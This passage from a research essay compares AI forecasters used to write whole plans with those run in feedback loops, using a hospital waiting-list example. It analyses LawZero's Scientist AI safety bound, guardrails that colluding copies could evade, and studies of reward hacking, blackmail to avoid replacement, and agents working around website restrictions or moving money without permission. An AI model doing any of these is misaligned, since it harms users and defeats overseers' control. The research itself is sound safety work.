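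If the managers ask for fewer than 100 patients on the list instead of fewer than 500, there might be only one good plan but still 500 harmful ones, since striking patients off works for any target. The reader then approves the good plan and 25 of the harmful ones, so 96% of the approved plans are harmful. More generally, the commenter JBlack expected good plans to become rare faster than harmful ones as problems get more complex. With $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one, a reader who misses only one harmful plan in a million would still approve $10^{44}$ harmful ones for each good plan.

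Adopting the approved plan with the highest forecast increases the risk of choosing a harmful one, because harmful plans can take shortcuts and so may have a slightly better chance of success. Say the forecasts for good plans are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.80, and those for harmful plans between 0.50 and 0.86. In the original example, about eight of the 50 harmful plans that the reader approved will have higher forecasts than any good plan could, so the managers are almost certain to adopt a harmful plan.

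Some commenters were more hopeful about finding rare good plans. The commenter jsteinhardt calculated that finding one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of selection and one in ten billion takes 33, which machine learning can often provide. Developers could ask people which of two plans is better, train a model to copy these judgements, and use the model to direct the search. Habryka objected that a person may need ten hours to judge one plan. At that rate, even if one plan in 100 million were good, finding the first would take about 100,000 years. Comparisons help because people can learn something from two bad plans, but habryka doubted that they help enough. Success can also be hard to achieve even when it is easy to recognise. For example, anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but it is still difficult to build one that drives safely.

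Jsteinhardt also suggested double-checking. If a second reader made as many mistakes as the first, but independently, only two or three of the 1,000 harmful plans would get past both, and about 2% of the approved plans would be harmful. JBlack replied that such checks are not independent. Suppose 40 of the 50 plans the first reader missed do a kind of harm that nobody at the hospital knows to look for. Even if the second reader catches the other ten, 29% of the approved plans are still harmful. A model trained to copy these readers would probably miss the same 40, and a search that used its verdicts could easily end up favouring those plans.

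Imitation reduces the share of harmful candidate plans before anyone reads them. Suppose the predictor writes the plans that careful managers would write, and these include only one harmful plan for every 100 good ones. After the same reader checks them, one harmful plan remains for every 2,000 good ones. Even without a reader, only about 1% of the workable plans are harmful, a far smaller share than in the searched set after reading. However, the plans are only as effective as those of careful managers, who might have no plan for getting the list below 100.

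Some of this advantage disappears if a program searches among the imitations. Suppose it collects 1,000 good plans and ten harmful ones, all written as careful managers would write them. The reader checks them, missing 5% of the harmful ones, and the managers adopt the approved plan with the highest forecast. With the same spread of forecasts as before, they have about an 8% chance of adopting a harmful plan, compared with one in 2,000 if they chose an approved plan at random. These figures are invented, and a real reader may miss far more than 5%, but a higher miss rate would strengthen the case for starting with better candidates.

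### Harm that nobody asked about

A reader can also approve a harmful plan without misreading anything in it. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth (2020) imagines someone asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user puts it online, which soon gives everyone access to clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The user would have learned this by asking the model, but never thought to ask.

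Nobody here has a hostile aim, and the plan doesn't give anyone more power. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, since the answer was correct. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at the hospital. The January plan might move anaesthetists from the night rota to Saturday hip surgery, and an emergency caesarean might then have to wait. The predictor could have accurately estimated the risk of that delay, but the managers asked only about hip patients.

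Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions, because people will mostly want powerful AI for problems they don't fully understand. He compares this to an aircraft with identical flap and landing-gear levers side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until the designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A designer has to fix such a problem only once, whereas users have to get it right every time. If each of 1,000 users has a 99% chance of asking the crucial question, the chance that all of them ask it is about 1 in 23,000.

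One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife. The usual argument for tool AI is only that it wouldn't work against its users. Accidents with other technologies have become rarer as people learned to handle them. This reply is fair where people can learn from small accidents, but it is less reassuring about the fusion generator, because nobody can take back a published design.

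Imitating experts may not help here either. Another commenter supposed that 99% of the people who invented such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, so every published design would come from the careless 1%. A model that accurately predicts how an article beginning "To make a fusion reactor" continues would then write what a careless inventor would write. The hospital's careful managers were easier to imitate because they expressed their care in the plans they wrote, while the careful inventors would leave no text to learn from.

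Another suggestion in the discussion was that the system should help only when it is confident that users understand the consequences of what they want. A scaffold around a predictor could partly do this by adding its own questions about harm to every plan request. Asking "Will this plan delay emergency operations?" would reveal the problem with the anaesthetists, but somebody has to think of that question beforehand. "Will this plan do serious harm?" covers far more, but the answer depends on how the predictor interprets "serious harm".

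## What can be guaranteed about a predictor, and what its users can undo

Asking a predictor "Will this plan do serious harm?" helps only if it answers honestly, and a predictor with a hidden aim could call a harmful plan safe. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that their training method is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. The argument covers only the predictor itself, and users who put it in a feedback loop or have it score plans can bring back much of what the training keeps out.

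### Separating claims from facts

Contextualisation is LawZero's name for rewriting the training text as records of who claimed what. If a hospital writes "Saturday surgery is as safe as weekday surgery" in its 2024 annual report, the training data would record only that the hospital made this claim in that report. The predictor has to work out from all its evidence whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proved statements count as plain facts.

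Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on contextualised data would mostly learn about the people who make it.

Users can then ask either what a hospital would claim about Saturday surgery or, in factual wording, whether it is safe. But plain facts are rare outside science, so the predictor gets little direct training on factual wording. Bengio and colleagues would make it consider, for every claim in the data, whether the claim's truth helps to explain why somebody made it. They treat the success of this method as an assumption that needs testing. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he had arguments that the meaning of factually worded statements would not drift during training,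 but could not completely rule it out. Such drift would make a guardrail of little use if it changed what "harm" meant.

### Training that ignores consequences

The training has a single target, which is the probability that follows from the evidence:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

$D_n$ is a fixed collection of $n$ records. $P_0$ is the prior before seeing any of them, and it gives simpler explanations more weight. The trained predictor $Q$ only approximates $P_n$.

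Consequence-invariance requires that nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions depend on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. Suppose the developers have two equally accurate versions, try each at a hospital for a month and keep the one whose forecasts turn out better. The rule forbids this, even though it resembles ordinary quality control, because it favours a version whose forecasts make the hospital more predictable. The developers may still train the predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, including the consequences of releasing its own answers.

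Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which training is consequence-invariant if swapping futures that are equally likely given the past doesn't change how training proceeds. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn. If the predictor publishes a probability between ¼ and ¾ that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 without ever being wrong, by forecasting "probably right" below 5 and "probably left" above it. Swapping left and right turns +5 into −5, so a predictor that is unaffected by the swap can't steer towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also concede that the condition is hard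 to check from a system's behaviour.

The rule applies to each training run separately, so later outcomes may enter the next run's data as ordinary records. Retraining yearly on the Monday program's records would therefore satisfy the rule, but it would defeat the broader aim of keeping consequences from influencing which predictor is selected.

### The bound

The theorem needs a definition of danger. The designers first name a harmful event $H$, such as "a patient suffers lasting harm because of a change to the schedule". The guardrail then compares the predicted risk of $H$ if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. It measures both in log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer when

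$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \geq \alpha.$$

If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69, so a threshold of $\alpha = 0.5$ blocks it.

A predictor is dangerous if its answers, after passing through this guardrail, raise the log-odds of $H$ over the whole period of use by more than a limit called $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. The predictor supplies the guardrail's estimates too, so it can be dangerous by underestimating harm. The theorem is

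$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose we take all the predictors that a network could be when its settings are still random and sort them into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from $P_n$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

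The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is

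$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors of a neural network are rarely independent, because it uses the same internal machinery for similar questions. If one predictor in a million misreads a common expression of distress, and that flaw alone causes all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction is at least $10^{-6}$. That would still be small, but nobody knows the real figure.

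$C_{\text{bad}}$ depends on whether training selects for the harmful outcome. In the talk, Bengio used the board game Go to show how rare successful agents are among random ones. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning line with probability $10^{-200}$. Go programs win because their developers reward them for winning. Training on outcomes can therefore overcome almost any rarity, and consequence-invariance removes the reward for outcomes. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it selects for.

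Neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The bound is best read as an account of what would have to go wrong, which is useful to a developer but doesn't give a hospital a probability to put in its risk register.

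The argument also measures danger by the estimates of $P_n$, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard counts as safe if the data contain no sign of it. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related concern, that nobody can work out what causes what from passive records without making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. Where the records don't settle what causes what, an honest predictor should report uncertainty, and a cautious guardrail would then withhold more answers.

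### Outside the theorem

LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, agentic scaffolds built on top of one, or several predictors that affect one another. For example, five hospitals might each send patients to the same private clinic because none of their predictors knew about the other four programs. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

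The theorem also doesn't cover isolated, accidental mistakes. That seems reasonable for a predictor that people consult now and then, since scattered errors rarely add up to a disaster. But a program that searches for the best forecast can find those errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, at random. The Monday program considers 260 actions in half a year, so even if all of them were harmful, the chance of the guardrail approving any would be under 3%. But if a program has the same predictor score a million plans in January, and 100,000 of them are harmful, the guardrail will approve about ten harmful plans. Those ten may well have the highest forecasts, since harmful plans can take shortcuts.

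Here, a few lines of code outside the predictor supply the coordination that the theorem treats as rare inside it. Bengio seems well aware of the problem, since he told his audience that designers must also make sure agents don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (2025) proposes estimating how wrong each harm forecast might be and using a stricter threshold where the uncertainty is large. This helps if the predictor's uncertainty estimates are high where its forecasts are unreliable. It helps less with confident mistakes, which a search will also find.

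LawZero presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. That is plausible for hidden goals. But when users supply the goals, accuracy works against safety, because a more accurate predictor also finds better ways to strike patients off the list.

### Small risks that add up

The guardrail evaluates each release separately. Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large risk, and that the theorem requires a separate assumption that this won't happen. The assumption would be necessary even with an ideal predictor that reported $P_n$ exactly.

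A feedback loop is the most obvious place for the guardrail to fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each Monday's change, such as removing one nurse from the night rota, raises the log-odds of lasting harm by just under that amount, starting from the risk left by the previous changes. The guardrail approves every change, yet a risk that began at 0.1% reaches 1.3% after 26 weeks, 15% after a year and 97% after two years.

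The natural remedy is to set a budget for the whole period. If the hospital allows a total rise of 0.5, each of the 26 changes may use about 0.019, and the final risk stays below 0.17%. Bengio and colleagues suggest this kind of budget for a system with a fixed end date, and leave the details to future work. Such a budget would suit a program that stops on 1 July. A program that runs until the list is under 500 has no fixed number of changes to divide the budget by, so it would have to keep a running total and stop when that total reached the budget.

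The guardrail can assess a January plan as a whole by estimating the risk if staff carry out all 26 steps. This catches the shrinking night rota if the predictor correctly predicts its effects. Managers could bypass the check, perhaps without meaning to, by submitting the plan one step at a time.

The guardrail measures the risk an answer adds compared with withholding it. That baseline makes sense if withholding is the cautious choice, but patients waiting for a new hip, for example, can get worse while the schedule stays as it is. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

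### Auditing the loop

LawZero proposes putting agency where people can see it, in a scaffold outside the predictor. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates what each action would do. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with fixed thresholds before it acts.

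By reading the Monday program's code, auditors could confirm that it has only one goal, that it stops on 1 July, and that no line sends results back to train the predictor. They could also check the list of permitted actions and delete any that would remove patients without treating them.

They could not tell from the code what the program will do in May, because that depends on forecasts the predictor hasn't made yet and on events that haven't happened. The program had no line about clerks or resistance when it worked around the clerk who cancelled Saturday sessions. The same code would be harmless with a poor predictor and formidable with an excellent one, so an audit would have to start again whenever the supplier improved the predictor, even if nobody had changed the program.

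Auditors should therefore run the program as well as read it. They could put it in a simulated hospital, have simulated staff obstruct its top-ranked option, and see whether it finds another way to the same end. This would apply the listener test to the whole system. Weekly logs would also help, but each entry would show only that one forecast was higher than another, and a worrying pattern might take months to appear.

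Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold make its choices by audited criteria, mostly measures of accuracy and predicted harm. A criterion such as "the highest chance of a short waiting list" is just as explicit, but it is a goal in the world, and they leave the requirements for scaffolds with that kind of agency to future work. Lu and Bengio would add independent checks, human approval for some decisions, and monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent can't influence. At the hospital, a separate team might count treated patients instead of trusting the length of the list.

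### Restricting the questions

A predictor's owner could refuse to answer questions that might let users turn it into an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a safe public version may need only two restrictions: users could ask questions only in factual wording, and they could not ask how agents behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the predictor would filter out such questions, along with any whose answers would likely cause significant harm.

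The restrictions would stop a program that works by imitation, since "What would a capable hospital manager do next?" is a question about an agent. They would not stop forecast-and-choose, which uses factual statements such as "If two more theatres open on Saturdays, fewer than 500 patients will be waiting on 1 July." The user can submit one such statement for each possible action and choose the action whose statement the predictor rates most probable.

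If the ban were read broadly enough to cover the length of a waiting list, because that depends on what surgeons, clerks and patients do, it would exclude nearly every forecast about human affairs. It would even exclude whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which Fornasiere and colleagues give as an example of a useful question. A ban narrow enough to keep the predictor useful therefore still allows forecast-and-choose.

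Limiting the number of questions would hinder some searches more than others. A limit of 1,000 a month would prevent anyone from scoring a million complete plans, but it would not affect the Monday program, which asks roughly 40 questions a month. A user could also stay within the limit by building a plan week by week in January, asking about ten options for each week and keeping the best before moving to the next. That takes 260 questions, although it may miss plans whose early steps help only later.

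The filter for harmful answers offers better protection. If a user asks how well it would work to strike off everyone who misses one telephone call, the filter can block the answer because the proposal is harmful. The user still pursues a short list, but gets no help judging that method. The filter is weaker when each question looks innocent. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden agent to pursue a plan. But without memory, the filter can't detect a user's repeated variations on the same plan unless the scaffold gives it a log. A harmless factual question may also have a dangerous answer, as when the answer to the request for a cancer cure includes building an agent.

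### Counterfactual queries and colluding copies

As another safeguard, the 2025 paper proposes asking the predictor for a forecast on the assumption that its answer will have no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. Under this assumption, a misleading forecast gives the predictor no advantage, because nobody reads it. A second copy of the predictor then checks whether showing the answer to real people would do harm.

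The assumption has to be possible. A conditional probability is a fraction,

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(x)},$$

and if the data rule out $x$, it becomes zero divided by zero. Training then accepts any answer, which leaves room for a hidden aim to choose one. "Suppose this AI had never existed" could run into this problem if the data mention the AI, while "Suppose this answer is deleted" should not. Fornasiere and colleagues use a related form during training, asking what would happen if the predictor gave a particular answer, whatever it would really have said. They call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem.

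None of this hinders the Monday program, which can ask for the chance of a short list if the answer is deleted and the theatres open on Saturdays anyway. That forecast is just as useful for choosing, because the program influences the hospital through the action and not through the published number. Counterfactual queries guard against a predictor that tries to influence its users, but they don't stop users from applying its forecasts to influence the world.

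In the LessWrong thread *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the critic who disputed the paper's sharp line between agents and other systems objected that the safeguard basically fails if copies of the predictor collude. A predictor with a hidden aim could give misleading answers whatever the question told it to assume, and the copy checking for harm would share that aim and approve the answers. The critic also expected any system good enough at broad prediction to learn how to collude, even if it had no goal of doing so.

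The 2026 theorem partly answers this. It counts a predictor that approves its own harmful answers as dangerous, so the argument holds even if the copies aren't independent, provided such predictors are rare. Showing that they are rare depends on the two numbers that nobody can compute. The 2025 paper adds that copies without memory have difficulty keeping up a shared plan, but that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from the wording of a question. A feedback loop makes that easier, because every question contains the growing record. A predictor that returns only probabilities can't write much into that record, but a chatbot can add its own plans and notes.

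*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter outside a model can reliably catch every harmful request or output. The 2025 paper's safeguards include a guardrail at least as capable as the system it checks, with extra time to reason about difficult cases. Bengio also proposes refusing whenever the predictor can't establish that the risk is low. Such a guardrail doesn't have to recognise every harmful plan, but it will also block good plans that it can't clear, and the hospital will be tempted to raise the risk threshold.

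## What experiments and incidents with language models show

Most practical evidence about requested plans and feedback loops comes from language models that are not pure predictors, because their developers have usually also trained them by reinforcement learning. According to Plaat and colleagues, the reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of the answer. A model's persistent pursuit of a goal in a loop may therefore result partly from this training.

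This could distort the evidence in either direction. Models that have learned to chase rewards may make loops look more dangerous than they would be with a pure predictor. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and a model without that training might do worse things in a loop.

### The missing experiment

A clean test would use the same base model, one trained only to predict text, and the same tasks throughout. The tasks could be simulated hospitals with a waiting-list target, several honest ways to reach it and at least one shortcut that nobody would approve. In the plan-only runs, the model would write every step at the start, and a program would carry out the steps without anyone reading them first. In the loop runs, the model would choose a step, see the result and choose again. The test should also include a blind loop, in which the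 model chooses one step at a time but sees only its own earlier choices. This would show how much of any difference between the plan-only and loop runs comes from feedback and how much comes from choosing the steps separately.

All the runs would need the same permitted actions and the same amount of computation. Halfway through some of them, simulated staff would block whichever method was working best. The researchers would record how often the model reached the target, how often it used the shortcut, and whether it found another way to the same result after the staff blocked its method.

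They would then repeat everything with the same model after reinforcement learning. Suppose these were the shares of runs that used unacceptable means:

| | Plan only | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 3% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 4% | 16% |

Anyone who tested only the trained model would conclude that the loop adds 12 percentage points of danger. But it adds only 2 points to the base model, and the other

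$$(16 - 4) - (3 - 1) = 10$$

points appear only when the loop and the training come together. These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily show the opposite pattern. By the usual statistical standards, telling 1% from 3% reliably takes about 770 runs of each kind, which is affordable for short simulated tasks.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment, and it would have problems. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers would have to put worked examples in the prompt, and the examples might introduce some goal-seeking. Recent training text probably also includes many transcripts of chatbots and agents, so a base model could imitate systems that were trained with reinforcement learning.

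### Planning in one go and acting step by step

The closest published comparison is *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested four language models on 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering parcels and placing patients in hospital wards. In the hospital tasks, some patients need isolation, and every transfer or discharge leaves a dirty bed that the plan must allow for. A hidden formal description of each task determined whether every action was allowed and whether the model had reached the goal.

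In the plan-only setting, a model read the task and wrote a complete list of actions. In the loop, the same model repeatedly chose whether to look up the rules, inspect the current situation or carry out an action. The best plan-only combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). The best loop solved 16 (40%), and all four models did worse in the loop.

This is surprising, because the loop didn't put the agents at a real disadvantage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent with enough calls need never do worse than it would by only writing a plan, because it can look up the whole task, write the same plan and carry it out one action at a time. The agents here had enough calls but didn't work that way. They inspected the situation before only 7% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never inspected it. Too little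 inspection can't explain the gap, though, since the plan-only models couldn't inspect anything either. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. At the hospital, this would mean moving a patient on Monday and then finding out that the new ward has no suitable bed.

The rules also put the loop at a disadvantage, because a single disallowed action ended the run. About two thirds of the loop runs on solvable tasks ended this way. Much of a feedback loop's power comes from trying again after a failure, as in the earlier twenty-step calculation, but the rules prevented this after a disallowed action. The researchers acknowledge that reporting errors instead of ending the run would have favoured the agents. They also used older models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which had not been trained to reason at length.

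Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and these may matter more for safety. The models recognised the impossibility in 22 of 240 plan-only attempts (about 9%) and 10 of 120 loop runs (about 8%), so they nearly always attempted the task with either method. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. When a plan-only model misses the impossibility, it produces a plan that won't work, whereas a loop starts acting. About nine in ten of the loop runs that missed the impossibility ended in a disallowed action. Such an action is harmless in a puzzle, but it could do harm in a hospital with an impossible waiting-list target.

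Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, found that a language model solved almost as many puzzles by writing complete plans as by acting in a feedback loop. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 102 block-stacking puzzles with three minutes for each. In the plan-only setting, the model wrote a complete solution, and if a checker rejected it, the model started again from scratch without being told why. In the loop, it moved one block at a time in a simulator, saw the new arrangement, and could reset at any time. It solved 65 puzzles (63.7%) in the plan-only setting and 68 (66.7%) in the loop, but each loop solution used 5.7 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With one run per puzzle, the difference of three puzzles could easily be chance. A conventional planning program with no language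 model solved 87.

In the loop, the model also gave up on six puzzles as unsolvable, four of which were solved in the plan-only setting. So not all language models are reluctant to give up, though giving up on a solvable puzzle is a different mistake from persisting with an impossible one.

The plan-only setting in this experiment was really a feedback loop of a crude kind, since each rejection told the program to try again. On the puzzles it failed to solve, it typically made 15 attempts. If every fresh plan had a 10% chance of being right, 15 independent attempts would include a right one

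$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$$

of the time. So Göbel and colleagues compared a yes-or-no verdict on a whole plan with a report after every move. The managers of a hospital can't carry out the January plan 15 times to see which version works, unless they have a very good simulator.

### When does feedback help?

Göbel and colleagues think their loop gained so little because of the kind of feedback it received. A programming agent gets error messages and failed tests, which come from its environment and point to the fault. The simulator confirmed that a move was allowed and showed the new arrangement, but the model had to assess its own progress toward the goal.

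This seems partly right, but the simulator's reports came from outside the model just as error messages do. Whether the feedback contains anything the model couldn't have worked out probably matters more. In a blocks puzzle, the rules and the starting arrangement determine everything that follows, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing by watching the blocks move. The tasks set by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues were also fully predictable, so feedback could only correct mistakes in reasoning. The private clinic is different, because nobody could work out in January, by reasoning alone, whether it is fast or slow.

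Loops look much better on tasks of the second kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length doubled about every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November with tasks that take people far longer, and found that public models were still improving rapidly but had become harder to measure.

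All of these results come from feedback loops. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each model in a scaffold, where it works on a task over many steps. The typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Nobody could write down all the steps in advance, because the later ones depend on errors that haven't appeared yet.

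METR doesn't run a plan-only comparison, though, so we can't tell from its figures how much of this ability comes from the loop. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Some of the rise in time horizons must therefore come from better single answers.

Training also makes the comparison harder. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, since a computer can check the answers. The same check can guide an agent during a task and supply its reward during training. A loop may be good at debugging because error messages are informative, or because the model has already practised on many programs. The missing experiment would separate these explanations.

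Agents are weaker where success is harder to define. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

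OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven results within one company. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring supplies a steady stream of new readings, so its high success rate fits the idea that informative feedback helps. The low rate for serving code fits it less well, because programmers also get error messages and test results when writing that code.

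A single look at the surroundings may provide some of the benefit. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) had agents write a high-level plan for a task on a website, explore the site and then write a new plan. It reports that the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals after this one round of replanning. However, the share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal language. The hospital could similarly request one plan in January and another in March. The managers would have only two plans to approve, but they might find the second less familiar and therefore harder to check.

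### Feedback that leads a model astray

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that feedback can also make a model's conduct worse. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It usually arises during training, but here the model's internal settings never changed, and the model only read the results of its earlier outputs and tried to improve on them.

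In one example, a model writes Twitter posts to increase engagement. It rewrites its previous posts to be more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In another, an agent has to pay an invoice but gets an error message saying the account doesn't have enough money, so it moves money from another account without permission. The first model repeatedly revises the same text, whereas the second changes its whole approach when it meets an obstacle.

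Neither request is harmful, and the first post or the first attempt at payment may be acceptable. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that tests which put each question to a model only once will miss the most harmful behaviour. Their results are the clearest evidence that a loop can add a danger that is absent from a single answer by the same model, but they don't show that the same would happen with a pure predictor.

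Newer models still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases while they were writing programs. A correct program fails a faulty test, so a good programmer would keep the program and question the test. The latest models often followed the incorrect feedback instead. Including faulty feedback in training reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained.

The Monday program could go wrong in the same way. If the booking system records Saturday operations a month late, Saturday surgery will seem to achieve nothing, and the program may replace it with something worse. The January plan would keep Saturday surgery because it can't respond to feedback. That is usually a weakness, but it protects a plan from false reports.

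Written instructions can reduce reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tested four ways to reduce it in long programming runs. As a baseline, it also gave the model a list of principles opposing reward hacking, and this worked well. The paper predicts that such instructions will become less effective in long runs, as scaffolds compress older text and groups of agents give one another conflicting orders, though it did not measure this. If the prediction is right, requesting a plan has an advantage, because the model writes the whole plan soon after reading the instructions.

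The paper's other methods don't rely on the model following instructions. They use simple detectors to look for signs of reward hacking in the model's internal activity, and some intervene only when the signal passes a threshold. METR checks the resulting behaviour, using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before it calculates a time horizon. This effort suggests that cheating is not rare among agents in loops.

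### Conduct with tools

Giving a model tools is different from giving it feedback, and some well-known cases of bad behaviour depended mainly on the tools. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

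Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few options other than blackmail, so the results are little help in estimating how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Realism was also a problem, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. The missing experiment would have to deal with the same difficulty.

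The blackmail required hardly any feedback. To compare the models, Anthropic gave each one a batch of emails and let it write a response, including any messages to send. A model that could only write plans might well have proposed the same email, but it would have reached someone only if whoever carried out the plan sent it.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

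A plan-only setting would have prevented some of these harms and not others. It matters whether a program carries out the plan unread, which removes only the feedback, or whether a person reads the plan and carries it out, which also takes the tools away from the model. The outcomes below are judgements about what would probably have happened, since nobody reran the cases:

| What happened | If a program had carried out one plan unread | If a person had read and carried out the plan |
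|---|---|---|
| Posts grew more toxic as the model tried to increase engagement | Less drift, because no results would have reached the model | Less drift, and the person could have left out offensive posts |
| An agent moved money after a payment failed | The payment would have failed and nothing more | The person could have asked the account's owner |
| Models sent blackmail emails in a simulation | The emails would still have gone out | An honest person would have refused to send them |
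| Claude worked around restrictions on real websites | Most attempts would have ended at the restriction | The person could have stopped and asked for permission |

A plan can include instructions for obstacles, such as "if the account is empty, use the savings account". The model would then have to foresee the obstacle and write down the workaround, so someone could object to it before anyone carried out the plan. In a feedback loop, the agent comes up with the workaround only when it meets the obstacle.

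### People as executors and checkers

The table's last column assumes that people can carry out a plan competently and recognise a bad one. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how true this is.

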